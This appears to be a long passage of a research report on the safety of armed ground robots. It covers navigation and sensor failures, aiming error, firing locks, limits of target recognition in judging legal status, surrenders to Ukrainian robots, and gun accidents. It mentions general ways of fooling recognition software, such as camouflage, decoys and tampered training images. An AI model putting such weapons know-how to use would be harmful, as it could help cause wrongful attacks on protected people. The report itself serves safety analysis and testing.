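Navigation faults are especially hard to detect from one moment to the next. In the outdoor smoke test, the failed lidar method had more than 20 times the overall position error of the combined system, but over short steps its error was only about a quarter larger (0.141 metres against 0.114). *Pushing Radar Odometry Beyond the Pavement* (2026) describes the same problem in an off-road comparison of two radar methods. One failed to complete a route. The other completed it with plausible estimates at each step but a large error in the overall path, which is the more dangerous result for an armed vehicle.

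Software meant to correct drift can add errors without warning. One radar program in the forest tried to correct the robot's estimated track by recognising places it had visited before. Over 48 runs it reported 9,860 matches, the great majority of them false because one stretch of forest road looks much like another. Its average error rose from 13 to about 57 per cent of the distance travelled.

### Why extra sensors may not help

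Extra sensors, like extra communication links, help most when they fail for different reasons. A low sun can blind the camera and smoke blocks the lidar, but the radar still measures distances in both conditions.

If two position estimates are each typically 10 metres out, for unrelated reasons, their average is typically about 7 metres out (10 ÷ √2), and a large disagreement between them is a sign that something has failed. If a shared cause pushes both 10 metres east, the average is still 10 metres out, and comparing the estimates does not reveal the error because they agree. With three sensors, two that share an error can outvote the correct one.

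A single cause can degrade several sensors or position estimates at once, which is easy to overlook. In the tunnel, the lidar and radar position estimates both used the robot's inertial sensor, so severe vibration could affect both. One of the forest lidar methods also depended on other sensors, because it started each calculation from the wheel and inertial estimate. Mud from the tracks can cover every window on the front of a vehicle, and a blow to a mast can shift all the sensors on it together. Possenti and colleagues warn that misaligned sensors can each still appear healthy, and that software which blends their data can hide a degraded sensor without identifying it.

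Spoofing is a good test of whether sensors are independent. False satellite signals don't affect inertial sensors, so they are a useful check, as *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) explains for phones. Inertial sensors can easily expose a sudden jump of 200 metres, but a gradual error is harder to catch because the check has to tolerate the sensors' own drift. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) cites research by Shen and colleagues in which false signals misled even production-grade systems that combined several sensors.

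An aerial drone gives a view from outside the dust and mud. The Modern War Institute article proposes that ground robots take navigation data from quadcopters overhead. This is a good idea, but the data arrive by radio, so jamming could block both the satellite signal and the drone data meant to replace it.

### From navigation error to weapon error

If a vehicle's position estimate drifts by 2 per cent of the distance driven, it will be off by 40 metres after 2 kilometres (0.02 × 2,000 m). If the army has forbidden the vehicle to enter a village, its geofence has to stop at least 40 metres short of the real limit. Otherwise the vehicle could drive into the village while its map still showed it outside.

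Margins need to be wider with the figures measured in the forest. The table applies these figures to a vehicle that drives 2 kilometres to a square wood, 200 metres on each side, and must then stay inside it.

| Drift | Margin after 2 km | Width left inside the wood | Share of the wood it can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (example) | 40 m | 120 m | 36% |
| 3.6% (forest average) | 72 m | 56 m | 8% |
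| 5.6% (worst forest route) | 112 m | none | none |

Even these margins may be too small, because the percentages are averages and many drives will be worse. Boxan's team also realigned the estimated track with the true one for each stretch it measured, so the percentages leave out heading error from earlier in the drive. A constant heading error of little more than 1 degree puts a vehicle 40 metres to one side after 2 kilometres. The best remedy is to correct the position along the way. If the vehicle can confirm its position at a known landmark every 500 metres, a 2 per cent drift never exceeds 10 metres.

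The 2-degree heading error that put a grenade about 35 metres off at 1 kilometre shifts a machine gun's line of fire just as far. If the software permits fire only within a certain sector, soldiers 30 metres outside its edge at that distance could be in the line of fire while the display shows the barrel inside the sector.

If a grenade is aimed using map coordinates, a 40-metre position error and a 35-metre aiming error put it 75 metres off target when they are in the same direction, or about 53 metres off when they are at right angles. An operator who aims through a camera fixed to the gun avoids both errors, because the camera and barrel turn together. But if a knock shifts the camera by 2 degrees relative to the barrel, the burst is again 35 metres off at 1 kilometre.

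### When to withdraw permission to fire

The simplest safeguards are self-checks. The vehicle can reject old images and scans, compare its satellite position with the movement of its wheels, and look for a patch of the image that never changes, which may be mud on the lens. It can also lock the gun when a calculated confidence score falls below a threshold.

A firing lock can be selective. If the satellite position doesn't match the position estimated from the wheels, the vehicle should stop using coordinates to aim, but an operator with a clear view through the gun camera can still aim. If the heading is doubtful, the permitted firing sector should shrink. When the sensor recovers, the operator should have to restore the permission deliberately, as after a lost link.

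The monitor that Mukherjee and colleagues built shows how hard it is to set a threshold. They trained it on clear-air data and set the alarm at a level that 1 per cent of those data exceeded. At five scans a second, that could produce about three alarms a minute, so they averaged the score over the last 50 scans, or ten seconds. The monitor made no needless switches between sensors in either clear-air run, though one run was on the route that had supplied the training data. Averaging over ten seconds is fine for choosing between lidar and radar, but a machine gun can fire 100 rounds in that time, so its checks must be much faster, which produces more false alarms.

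Soldiers can fairly object that a vehicle which stops at every doubt is useless in combat, because fighting creates smoke and dust, and the gun raises some of that dust. Suppose a check runs every second and wrongly locks the gun once in 1,000 times. During a 48-hour watch, the gun would lock about 173 times, or once every 17 minutes. If each lock took two minutes to check and rearm, the gun would be out of action for nearly six hours in total, and an enemy who noticed could use smoke to cause more locks. Better checks also need more computing power. RAND points out that processing on board makes a robot more expensive and complex, while processing elsewhere depends on the communications link.

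The objection is weaker when an operator is connected, because the vehicle can send a warning and the operator can look at the picture and decide within seconds. It is strongest for a weapon meant to fire by itself without a link, because no operator is available to check. But an undetected fault is also most dangerous in such a weapon, so the objection is a poor reason to loosen the threshold.

Trials could show whether a workable threshold exists. Testers would need an independent record of the vehicle's true position and heading, and would introduce faults at known times, in dust and smoke as well as clear air. For each threshold, they would measure how often the gun locked before the error exceeded the safety margin and how many times a day it locked needlessly. An army might require the gun to lock before the error reaches 40 metres in nearly every case, and accept one needless lock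 a day. If no threshold meets both requirements, the vehicle needs better sensors or must leave the decision to fire to a connected operator.

Testers need an independent record of the vehicle's true position to tell whether an alarm came in time. When Mukherjee's team changed which measurements its monitor used, the first alarm on the same smoky run came between 74 and 125 seconds after the start. A vehicle driving at 7 km/h covers almost 100 metres in the 51 seconds between those times.

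Testers should also keep the worst runs in their results. The averages in *SUPER ODOMETRY 2.0* (2026) exclude runs on which every comparison method failed, such as those in dense smoke. That may be reasonable for comparing navigation methods, but a trial of an armed vehicle has to include such runs because they are when locking the gun matters most.

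## Mistaking people for targets

A robot with clean sensors and an accurate position can still aim at the wrong person. Finding a lawful target involves three tasks, which descriptions of "target recognition" often treat as one. Detection means finding a person in the picture. Classification means describing what is visible, such as a uniform, a rifle or a truck. Judging status means deciding whether the law allows an attack on that person, who may be a fighter, a civilian, a medic or a soldier *hors de combat*.

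Software has become good at detection and fairly good at classification. Judging a person's legal status is much harder because status depends on what the person is doing and why, and two people with opposite status can look the same on camera.

| What the camera shows | Lawful target if | Protected if |
|---|---|---|
| A man in uniform with a rifle | He is an enemy infantryman | He is a medic, who may carry a light weapon to defend his patients |
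| A soldier lying still in a field | He is waiting in ambush | He is unconscious or too badly wounded to fight |
| An unarmed soldier walking towards the robot | He is on his way to collect ammunition | He is coming to surrender |
| A man in ordinary clothes digging beside a road | He is laying a mine | He is mending a water pipe |

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine, protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender or are too wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. A single picture may show a raised hand, but it can't show whether the man threw a grenade two seconds earlier. The treaty also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they doubt whether that person is one.

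A box marked "soldier, 97 per cent" on the operator's screen shows only how the software has classified a person. Software that recognised every uniform correctly could still direct fire at wounded soldiers.

### When most alerts are wrong

Even a good recognition system can be wrong about most of the people it flags if few of the people it scans are lawful targets. Suppose a system correctly flags 95 per cent of lawful targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. If it scans 1,000 people around a village, of whom 10 are lawful targets, it will flag about 9.5 of those 10 and about 20 of the other 990, so about two in three of the people it flags will not be lawful targets.

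Suppose the same system scans 1,000 people in a network of trenches, 900 of them lawful targets. It flags about 855 of the targets and 2 of the other 100 people, so about one flag in 430 is wrong, although the software is unchanged. An army that tested the system in the trenches could truthfully report that more than 99 per cent of the people it flagged were lawful targets, then use it in the village and find that most of the people it flagged there were not.

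At these rates, half the flags are right when about one person in 49 is a lawful target. In the village, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05 per cent, a fortieth of its current level, for 19 out of 20 flags to be right.

The trench result is also less reassuring than it looks, because the 2 per cent is an average over everyone who is not a lawful target. Some of these people, such as soldiers who have just surrendered, look almost exactly like infantrymen, while others, such as old women on crutches, look nothing like them. If all 100 protected people in the trenches are surrendering soldiers, and the software goes mainly by uniforms, it may flag them as often as it flags fighters. It would then flag 95 of them instead of 2, and one flag in ten would be wrong. A useful test would therefore measure the false alarm rate separately for civilians, medics, the wounded and people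 surrendering.

### Why a second look may not help

With a camera that takes 25 pictures a second, an apparently easy way to reduce false alarms is to fire only if the software flags the same person several times in a row. If the errors were independent, requiring three flags in a row would cut a 2 per cent false alarm rate to 0.0008 per cent (0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02).

Pictures taken a fraction of a second apart show the same man holding the same shovel, so if the software mistakes the shovel for a rifle once, it will probably do so again. Suppose that 1 per cent of civilians always look like fighters to the software, and that flicker in the picture adds another 1 per cent of false alarms at random. Requiring the software to flag a person in three consecutive pictures removes nearly all the random errors but none of the persistent ones. The false alarm rate can't fall below about 1 per cent,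 however many pictures the software examines.

Checking more pictures can also increase the risk of misidentification. Suppose the robot reacts to any single flagged picture, and each civilian in view has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged in each picture. At 25 pictures a second, the chance of at least one false flag in a second of video is about 22 per cent for each civilian (1 − 0.99²⁵).

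A second check, like an extra sensor, is useful if it fails in different ways from the first. A view from above might show that the "rifle" has a blade on the end. Waiting can also help if the man starts to dig. An operator can radio a neighbouring unit to ask whether anyone has sent a repair crew down that road.

### Distance and cover

At long range, a picture may contain enough detail to detect a person but too little to classify them. In the 1950s John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army, measured how much detail an observer needs for such tasks. Converted to pixels, his results mean that an observer has an even chance of detecting an object about 2 pixels across its narrow side, of recognising what kind of object it is at about 8 pixels, and of identifying it more exactly at about 13.

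With a thermal camera that has 640 pixels across a 20-degree field of view, Johnson's rule gives an operator an even chance of noticing a man half a metre wide at about 460 metres, recognising him as a person at about 115 metres and identifying him more exactly at about 70 metres. A lens with a 5-degree view multiplies each distance by four but covers only a quarter of the width. A heavy machine gun can kill at well over a kilometre, which is farther than the operator is likely to recognise a person through either lens. Software may do better or worse than Johnson's observers, but it cannot recover detail that the camera did not record. At 200 metres, each pixel of the wide view covers about 11 centimetres, so a rifle barrel is much thinner than a pixel and a raised hand fills one or two.

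Cover first hides what best shows whether a man is still fighting. In a trench, his head and perhaps his shoulders are visible, but the earth hides his hands, his weapon and any bandage. Dust and thermal crossover can hide even more of him.

### When the war changes and the software does not

Recognition software learns from examples, so it works best on people and vehicles that resemble those examples. Domain shift is the difference between the examples and what the robot encounters later. For example, soldiers who wore green in the training pictures put on white oversuits in winter. Bulky coats change a body's shape and the heat it gives off. An army introduces a new helmet, or runs short of uniforms and lets its soldiers wear whatever they can buy.

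Opposing armies may also use the same equipment. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both use Soviet-designed vehicles such as the MT-LB armoured carrier, and each captures vehicles from the other. Software could correctly classify an MT-LB and still be wrong about who is inside. Soldiers often wear coloured tape to identify their side, but a thermal camera does not record colour. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, describe the same problem with the red cross and red crescent, which a pilot may be unable to see through an infrared sensor.

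Where targets are rare, even a modest shift in conditions can add many false alarms. If winter clothing raises the false alarm rate in the village from 2 to 6 per cent, the system wrongly flags about 59 people instead of 20, and six out of seven flags are wrong even if its detection rate is unchanged.

Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, add that the legal definitions can change as well as the uniforms. The paper is a short advocacy piece with no measurements, but the point is sound. A ceasefire, for example, changes soldiers' legal status overnight without changing how they appear on camera.

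Retraining on new pictures helps, but someone has to notice that the old ones no longer match how people look. The Pentagon's rule requiring new approval after substantial changes may not cover this, because few officers would consider a delivery of winter coats a substantial change.

### What public tests measure

Armies and manufacturers seldom publish error rates for the recognition software on their weapons. Litnarovych reports in *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers on the Front* that DevDroid advertises "autonomous target detection, acquisition, and tracking" for its Droid TW-7.62. The description doesn't give a detection rate or false alarm rate, or explain what the software classifies as a target.

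Civilian tests give some idea of what is possible. *LLVIP* (Jia, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of more than 15,000 matched pairs of ordinary and infrared street pictures, most taken in the dark, with the pedestrians labelled. The researchers trained standard detectors on part of the collection and tested them on the rest. YOLOv5, a widely used detector, had an average precision of about 91 per cent on the ordinary pictures and about 95 per cent on the infrared ones. Average precision is higher when a detector finds more of the people with fewer false alarms. Later systems that combine the two cameras have scored higher on the same pictures.

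These are impressive detection results, but the people in the pictures are city pedestrians, most of them upright and none of them hiding. The only label is "pedestrian", so the test does not measure whether a system can classify uniforms or weapons or judge a person's status. The test pictures also come from the same collection as the training pictures, which keeps domain shift small. A score of 95 per cent on this test is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would perform on a muddy man in a trench.

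Scoring rules can also leave out hard cases. *Pedestrian Detection* (Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, 2012) set a standard that many later tests adopted. Its main score, called "reasonable", leaves out people less than 50 pixels tall and those with more than about a third of the body hidden. With the wide-angle camera described above, a standing man is 50 pixels tall at about 66 metres, so such a score would exclude everyone further away, as well as most people in a trench.

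A military trial would have to include people crawling, carrying casualties, wearing captured clothing and surrendering, all within the gun's range. The testers would also need to know each person's true status, which is easy with actors but very hard with combat footage.

### Deliberate deception

Soldiers have long tried to fool the people looking for them, and they will try to fool software too. Camouflage makes a person harder to detect, and decoys give the software false objects to classify. An enemy may also exploit patterns that affect software but that people ignore, or tamper with the images used to train the software.

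The best-known demonstration comes from a US military research project, which Paul Scharre describes in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent several days training a system to detect Marines walking around. Eight Marines then tried to approach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. They moved or covered themselves in ways that the training had not included, and a human sentry would have spotted most of them at once. The trial was too small and informal to measure how well such systems perform, and detectors have improved a great deal since. It does show that opponents will look for whatever a system's designers left out, so a test with cooperative subjects will overstate how well the system works.

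Deception that makes a robot miss an enemy soldier mainly endangers the robot's own side. Deception can also draw fire onto the wrong people, which is more worrying for everyone else. This can happen when fighters dress like local farmers and an army responds by loosening its definition of a fighter. Feigning surrender in order to kill is a war crime partly because each time somebody does it, soldiers become less willing to believe the next person who raises their hands. Software designers will be under pressure to make robots equally likely to reject a surrender.

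### Who recognised the surrenders

Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian ground robots several times. In every case reported in enough detail to tell, a person recognised the surrender, although headlines can give the impression that the robots did.

O'Grady and Korolchuk (2025), in *Ukraine's Land Drone Use Doubles As Russian Troops Fear Of Them Grows*, give the best account of the earliest case, in the Kharkiv region in June 2025. They reviewed the 3rd Assault Brigade's footage for the Washington Post and interviewed the commanders. The brigade used small robots that were packed with explosives but had no cameras, so the driver steered using video from an aerial drone. One robot had already blown up in the Russian dugout, and a second had stopped a few feet from the entrance, when a soldier put out a piece of cardboard on which he had written that they wanted to surrender.

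The crew saw the sign on the aerial drone's feed. The pilot lowered the drone towards the soldier to show they had understood, then tilted it to show him which way to walk. Two unarmed men followed it to Ukrainian troops, who took them prisoner. The company's commander, watching from his command post, feared a trap.

The ground robot had no camera, so it could not have recognised anything. The men survived because it waited outside the dugout while people watched from above. If the crew had set it to explode on arrival, the sign would have come too late to save them.

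The brigade's version, in Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*, gives the same account of the sign, the two survivors and the drone that led them away. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* also reports that Ukrainian forces read the message through a drone. Both articles rely on the brigade, so the Washington Post's review of the footage is the closest to an outside check. The commander later told Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko that his unit took the position "without a single shot being fired". That is true only of gunfire, since an aerial drone and a ground robot had already exploded there.

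Other versions differ on important facts. Charter 97's *For The First Time In The History Of Wars, The AFU Robots* (2025) retells the Washington Post's story but describes the two unarmed men as "armed" and gives artificial intelligence part of the credit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that a ground robot launched a rocket and broadcast "Surrender or die", after which 17 Russians came out with their hands up. That may have been a different operation, but if it was the same one, the version with two men has much better support. A clear surrender is legally valid even if the person is carrying a weapon, but software that treated every armed man as a threat would have spared the two men in the Post's version and shot them in Charter 97's.

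In January 2026 three Russians surrendered near Lyman to a Droid TW-7.62, a robot armed with a machine gun. Litnarovych describes it as remotely operated, and DevDroid said that the mission "was completed remotely", although Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian* (2026) calls it an "autonomous combat machine". The men came out with their arms raised, one apparently covered in blood, and a separate drone seems to have been watching, according to Tangermann's *Russian Soldiers Seen Surrendering to Gun-Wielding Robot*. An operator almost certainly decided to hold fire, but none of these accounts identifies the operator or the camera used to make the decision.

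The robot played an even smaller part near Huliaipole. A reconnaissance soldier with the call sign Mengel says in Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026) that Russian fighters heard a machine gun close by and surrendered without thinking about who was firing it. Ukrainian soldiers following the robot took them prisoner. The Insider reports that in Ternuvate, where men lay down in front of a robot, the machine had first opened fire on the building they were sheltering in. The firing stopped when they came out, but The Insider doesn't specify whether a person or the robot stopped it.

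The largest claim concerns Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counteroffensive in 2026 that used armed robots and ended with more than 250 Russian prisoners. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports that the army's video shows human captors guarding a long column of men, and that CNN could not independently verify it. In NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026), the chief of staff of the corps that ran the operation says the Russians surrendered after his troops surrounded them and they ran out of adequate food and water. Hunger and encirclement explain these surrenders at least as well as the robots do. The armed robots were also remotely controlled, according to The Straits Times' *Operation Vivaldi*.

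The same surrender can also be counted twice. In April 2026, President Zelensky announced a historic first, which Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t* (2026) identifies as the 2025 surrender in the Kharkiv region and The Insider treats as a new event. 404 Media points out that Zelensky gave too little detail to settle the question. The Lowy Institute calls the January case near Lyman "likely the first" surrender to a remotely piloted ground vehicle, apparently leaving out the one in 2025.

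### What the successful surrenders leave out

Surrendering soldiers have to show that they are giving up, and then they need to know that somebody has understood and where to go. The aerial drone signalled this in 2025 by dropping lower and tilting. UNITED24 Media reports that in several cases during the following winter, operators kept surrendering soldiers in view and directed them until troops could take them into custody. It also describes five soldiers who gave up after a drone broadcast a warning. A ground robot with a gun, one camera and no loudspeaker can do very little of this. If its link fails after the soldiers have put down their weapons, they won't know whether it will fire.

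The reported cases cannot show how often even human operators recognise a surrender. An army is glad to publish video of people taken prisoner after a crew recognised their surrender, but people killed because a crew missed their surrender look like any other casualties of an attack. To estimate how often this happens, an independent investigator would have to examine the recordings of attacks in which nobody survived.

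Wounded men appear even less often in these accounts. The bloodstained soldier at Lyman could walk and raise his arms. The law also protects a man too badly hurt to do either, but he has no way to signal. On a thermal camera he is a warm shape lying on the ground, much like a sniper. An operator might notice a severed leg, or remember that the shape has not moved since an explosion an hour ago. Software could also track how long a person has been still, but it could not determine from that alone whether he was dying or lying in wait.

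### Could a machine make fewer mistakes than a soldier?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that armed robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. His argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) starts with the fact that a robot does not need to protect itself. A frightened soldier may shoot at a shape in a doorway because waiting could get him killed. An army can program a robot to wait and accept the risk of losing it. Software also has no anger or wish for revenge, and it can combine data from more sensors than a soldier carries. Arkin cites a US Army survey in which about a tenth of the soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted to unnecessarily hitting civilians or damaging their property.

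The argument compares machines with soldiers, who also make many mistakes, so machine errors alone do not refute it. Devitt and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which Western-led forces in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan harmed civilians. Some resulted from deliberate decisions that the military gain outweighed the harm, but human error caused the vast majority. Decision-makers either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for fighters. These errors occurred even though the forces had lawyers and, in some campaigns, reviewed every strike.

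That record supports Arkin's argument less than it seems to. It covers only incidents in which something went wrong, so it contains no error rate to compare with a machine's. Software that never gets tired could well be better at detecting a civilian at the edge of the picture. But many of the mistaken identifications came from reading hostile intent into innocent behaviour, or from connecting intelligence with the wrong person or place. Software has had the least success at judging behaviour, and even a perfect camera would not correct the errors in connecting intelligence.

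The survey of troops in Iraq has a similar limit. A robot without a temper would not kick a civilian or break his door, because those are crimes of anger, but shooting a civilian by mistake has different causes.

To test Arkin's claim, an army would have to put soldiers and software through the same scenes with the same information and compare how often each attacked a protected person. The scenes would need to include all the difficult cases, such as surrenders and wounded men, in the proportions a robot would meet. The test would also have to count missed attackers, because a machine could avoid shooting civilians by never firing, and soldiers would not want such a machine beside them.

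Autonomous ground robots should be compared with remote operators, not frightened soldiers. The operator of a Droid sits kilometres away and loses a machine rather than his life if he waits too long. Remote operation already provides most of the restraint that Arkin expects from a robot with nothing to fear, and it keeps a person in control who can recognise a handwritten sign. Operators are still under some pressure, since Russian forces hunt them and infantry may be depending on their gun, but advocates of autonomy have to show that software does better than these operators.

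Even if robots make fewer mistakes per encounter than soldiers, they can wrongly shoot more people if they confront more of them. Suppose that soldiers wrongly shoot 3 out of every 100 protected people they confront, while a robot wrongly shoots 1. If cheap robots let the army confront ten times as many people, the number of victims rises from 3 to 10. Different soldiers also make different mistakes, whereas robots running the same software share its faults. If that software mistakes a new kind of coat for body armour, all the robots will start making the same mistake at the same time.

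Arkin accepts much of this. He proposes using such machines only alongside soldiers and in narrow kinds of mission, and he has supported a moratorium on deploying them until they can meet the standard he describes. The ICRC would object to them even if they met that standard.

### Using recognition only to forbid an attack

In *The Humanitarian Imperative for Minimally-Just AI in Weapons* (2021), Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz, one of Devitt's co-authors, propose a more modest use of the same technology. They call it "minimally-just AI", or MinAI. The software looks for things that a weapon must not attack, such as a red cross, a red crescent or a person surrendering, and stops the attack if it finds one. It never chooses a target. Devitt and colleagues similarly want AI to identify protected people and objects to catch human mistakes.

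The attraction is that most of the software's errors do no new harm to the people the law protects.

| Who is in view | The operator | The software | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected person | Fires | Recognises the protection | The software prevents a wrongful attack |
| Protected person | Fires | Misses it | A wrongful attack, as without the software |
| Lawful target | Fires | Sees no protection | The attack goes ahead |
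| Lawful target | Fires | Wrongly sees protection | The attack stops, which may endanger the operator's own side |
| Anyone | Holds fire | Either answer | No attack, because the software cannot start one |

Mediocre software would be useful in this role, though it would be unacceptable for choosing targets. Suppose that operators order 1,000 attacks, of which 20 would hit protected people by mistake. If the software recognises 60 per cent of the protected people and wrongly stops 5 per cent of the lawful attacks, it prevents 12 of the 20 mistakes and blocks 49 lawful attacks. An army would have to decide whether to accept about four blocked lawful attacks for each mistake prevented.

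The benefit would disappear if operators became careless because they expected the software to catch their mistakes. If the software had a 60 per cent chance of catching each mistaken order, and operators gave 50 such orders instead of 20, there would still be 20 wrongful attacks, as many as without the software.

An enemy could also abuse the protection by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks, or by sending men with raised hands to capture a robot that cannot shoot them. Both are already illegal, but the law has not entirely prevented them. A reasonable compromise is to let a connected operator override the block after a second look, record the decision, and keep the gun locked if the link is down. Occasionally losing a robot to a false surrender is much better than shooting men who are really surrendering.

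A robot could avoid firing on some protected sites without recognising them in an image, by storing their locations as no-fire areas with a margin for errors in its own position. Such locations may already be available. In 2015 a US aircraft struck a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan whose location the charity had already given to the military. Stored locations work for hospitals, but not for an aid station that has just moved into a tent.

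An army might wrongly treat MinAI's failure to detect a protected person as permission to fire. Most civilians wear no protective emblem and make no gesture of surrender, so software that checks for these signs will not identify a woman carrying firewood as protected. If the robot may fire at anyone the software does not recognise as protected, this reverses the rule that a person whose status is in doubt must be presumed a civilian. MinAI is safe only as an extra check on a decision to attack that someone has already made on good grounds.

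## Unintended fire and the human supervisor

An armed robot can hit the wrong person even when its operator has correctly identified a target. The gun may fire without a command, or the turret may turn while the gun is firing. The command may also arrive after the people in view have moved.

### How a gun fires at the wrong moment

Designers put at least two separate switches in the trigger circuit so that one failed switch can't fire the gun.

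Some faults make a gun fire when nobody is pressing the trigger. After long firing, a hot barrel can ignite the round in the chamber, which gunners call a cook-off. In a "runaway gun", worn parts fail to catch the bolt, and the gun keeps firing after the gunner lets go of the trigger. A soldier beside the gun can twist the ammunition belt to stop the feed, but a robot has nobody beside it, and opening the firing circuit doesn't stop the gun. The crew's main protection is to keep the barrel pointed in a safe direction until the gun has cooled or used up its belt.

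Software can also keep a gun firing. Suppose the operator's station sends one message to start firing and another to stop. If the stop message is lost, the gun keeps firing, at ten rounds a second if its rate is 600 a minute. A safer design sends a stream of fire messages, each valid for at most half a second, so the gun stops within half a second of the last message.

Operators can be wrong about which mode is active. *Machine Failing* (2024) discusses the destroyer USS John McCain, which hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The helmsman believed he had lost steering, but the crew had passed it to another console without realising. On an armed robot, the equivalent mistake would be to think the turret is only tracking people when it is in a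 mode that fires at them.

Delay can make an order to fire wrong even when it matches what the supervisor sees on the screen. A person running at 3 m/s moves 1.5 metres in half a second and 6 metres in two seconds. Even 1.5 metres is about three times the width of a man, so a burst aimed at where the runner appears on the screen could miss him and hit somebody behind him.

*Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010) shows how a high satellite link can add half a second of delay. The video signal takes about a quarter of a second to reach an operator on another continent, and the command takes another quarter to get back. Starlink's satellites fly much lower, so the distance adds far less delay, but processing the video and resending lost data also take time. The operator's reaction might add another half second. With a total delay of one second, the runner is 3 metres from where he appeared.

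### The SWORDS robots in Iraq

The best-known story about an armed robot's gun moving by itself concerns SWORDS, a small American tracked robot with a remotely controlled light machine gun. The Army declared the robots ready in 2004 but held them back over safety, partly because they sometimes spun out of control, according to Lemonodor's *SWORDS* (2007). Weak signals could also delay an order by up to eight seconds, long enough for someone running at 3 metres per second to cover 24 metres. Engineers reworked the robots before the Army sent three to Iraq in June 2007.

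In April 2008 Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems, told a robotics conference that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move". He also confirmed that no robot had fired when it wasn't supposed to. Popular Mechanics reported that the Army had pulled the robots off the battlefield almost immediately. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) reported that the robots had apparently tried to aim at their own side, but Fahey, as quoted, did not say where the gun was pointing.

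About a week later, Wired's defence blog, Danger Room, published a correction, *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008). Fahey told the blog that SWORDS was still deployed. A spokeswoman for the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, called the story "an urban legend" and said there had been three uncommanded movements, all before a safety certification in 2006. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint caused another, and the company then doubled the wiring and the solder. In the third, testers left the robot running on a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours. When its motor began to overheat, the robot switched the motor off and slid back down.

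The correction left some discrepancies unresolved. National Defense's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* quotes Fahey as saying that "everybody lost confidence in it" after the turret moved without a command. In *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, written almost a decade after the deployment, Magnuson reports that the chassis moved, rather than the turret, during a demonstration for senior officers shortly before the robots left. That timing is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that every incident came before the 2006 certification.

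The robots stayed in Iraq, but in fixed positions behind sandbags. Shay quotes a project official who wrote that soldiers had used them for surveillance and guard duty and had not used the gun in combat. None of these accounts documents a gun moving by itself in Iraq. Uncommanded movements did happen before deployment, although the details come from a company defending its product.

Designers can learn more from the slide down the slope than from the other two incidents. A function meant to protect the motor also removed the force holding the robot in place. A brake that locks when the power goes off would have prevented the slide. The incidents also had a lasting effect, as the Army never built the 80 additional armed robots it had a requirement for.

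### The anti-aircraft gun at Lohatlha

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 at the Lohatlha training ground. The twin-barrelled 35 mm gun had a crew of four beside it and was not a robot, but a robot's turret can have a similar mechanical fault. The accident also shows how little time anyone has to react.

*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), the defence minister's statement to parliament, describes eight guns in a row, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets up to 2 kilometres away. The gun on the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing, which was normal practice. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 rounds along the line of guns.

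The first press reports described a much longer burst. Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) reported that the gun sprayed hundreds of shells while an officer tried to stop it. The minister said the burst lasted less than a second, and Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) quotes him as saying one-eighth of a second. Neither of his figures fits the weapon's rate of fire, which is about 550 rounds a minute from each barrel. At that rate, 15 to 20 rounds take roughly two seconds, which is still too short for most people to understand what is happening and reach a switch.

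The explanations also conflicted. ITWeb reported that the defence force was investigating a possible software glitch, although the force's spokesman assumed the problem was mechanical. Jim O'Halloran of Jane's, a defence publisher, suggested a shell had jammed and its propellant had ignited, setting off other ammunition and spinning the turret. He called it "a very tragic accident, but it is not a robot gone out of control", according to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007).

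A board of inquiry found a different mechanical fault. Semono (2008) reports in *Lekota* that a part had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive. The army had 48 of these guns, and the board found sheared pins in ten of them. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the board and the police both ruled out software and human negligence. But Richard Young, who ran a defence electronics company, was sure there had been negligence. He said the available information suggested that nobody had fitted the end-stops, which physically limit how far a gun can turn and also cut power to its mount.

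The board's explanation is the most convincing because it found damage in other guns of the same type. O'Halloran was speculating a week after the accident. Young could also be right about the end-stops, since a broken part would explain why the gun could swing and missing end-stops would explain why nothing stopped it. In electric mode, a computer would have kept the barrel within set limits, but that day the crews were using manual mode, which relies on a clamp.

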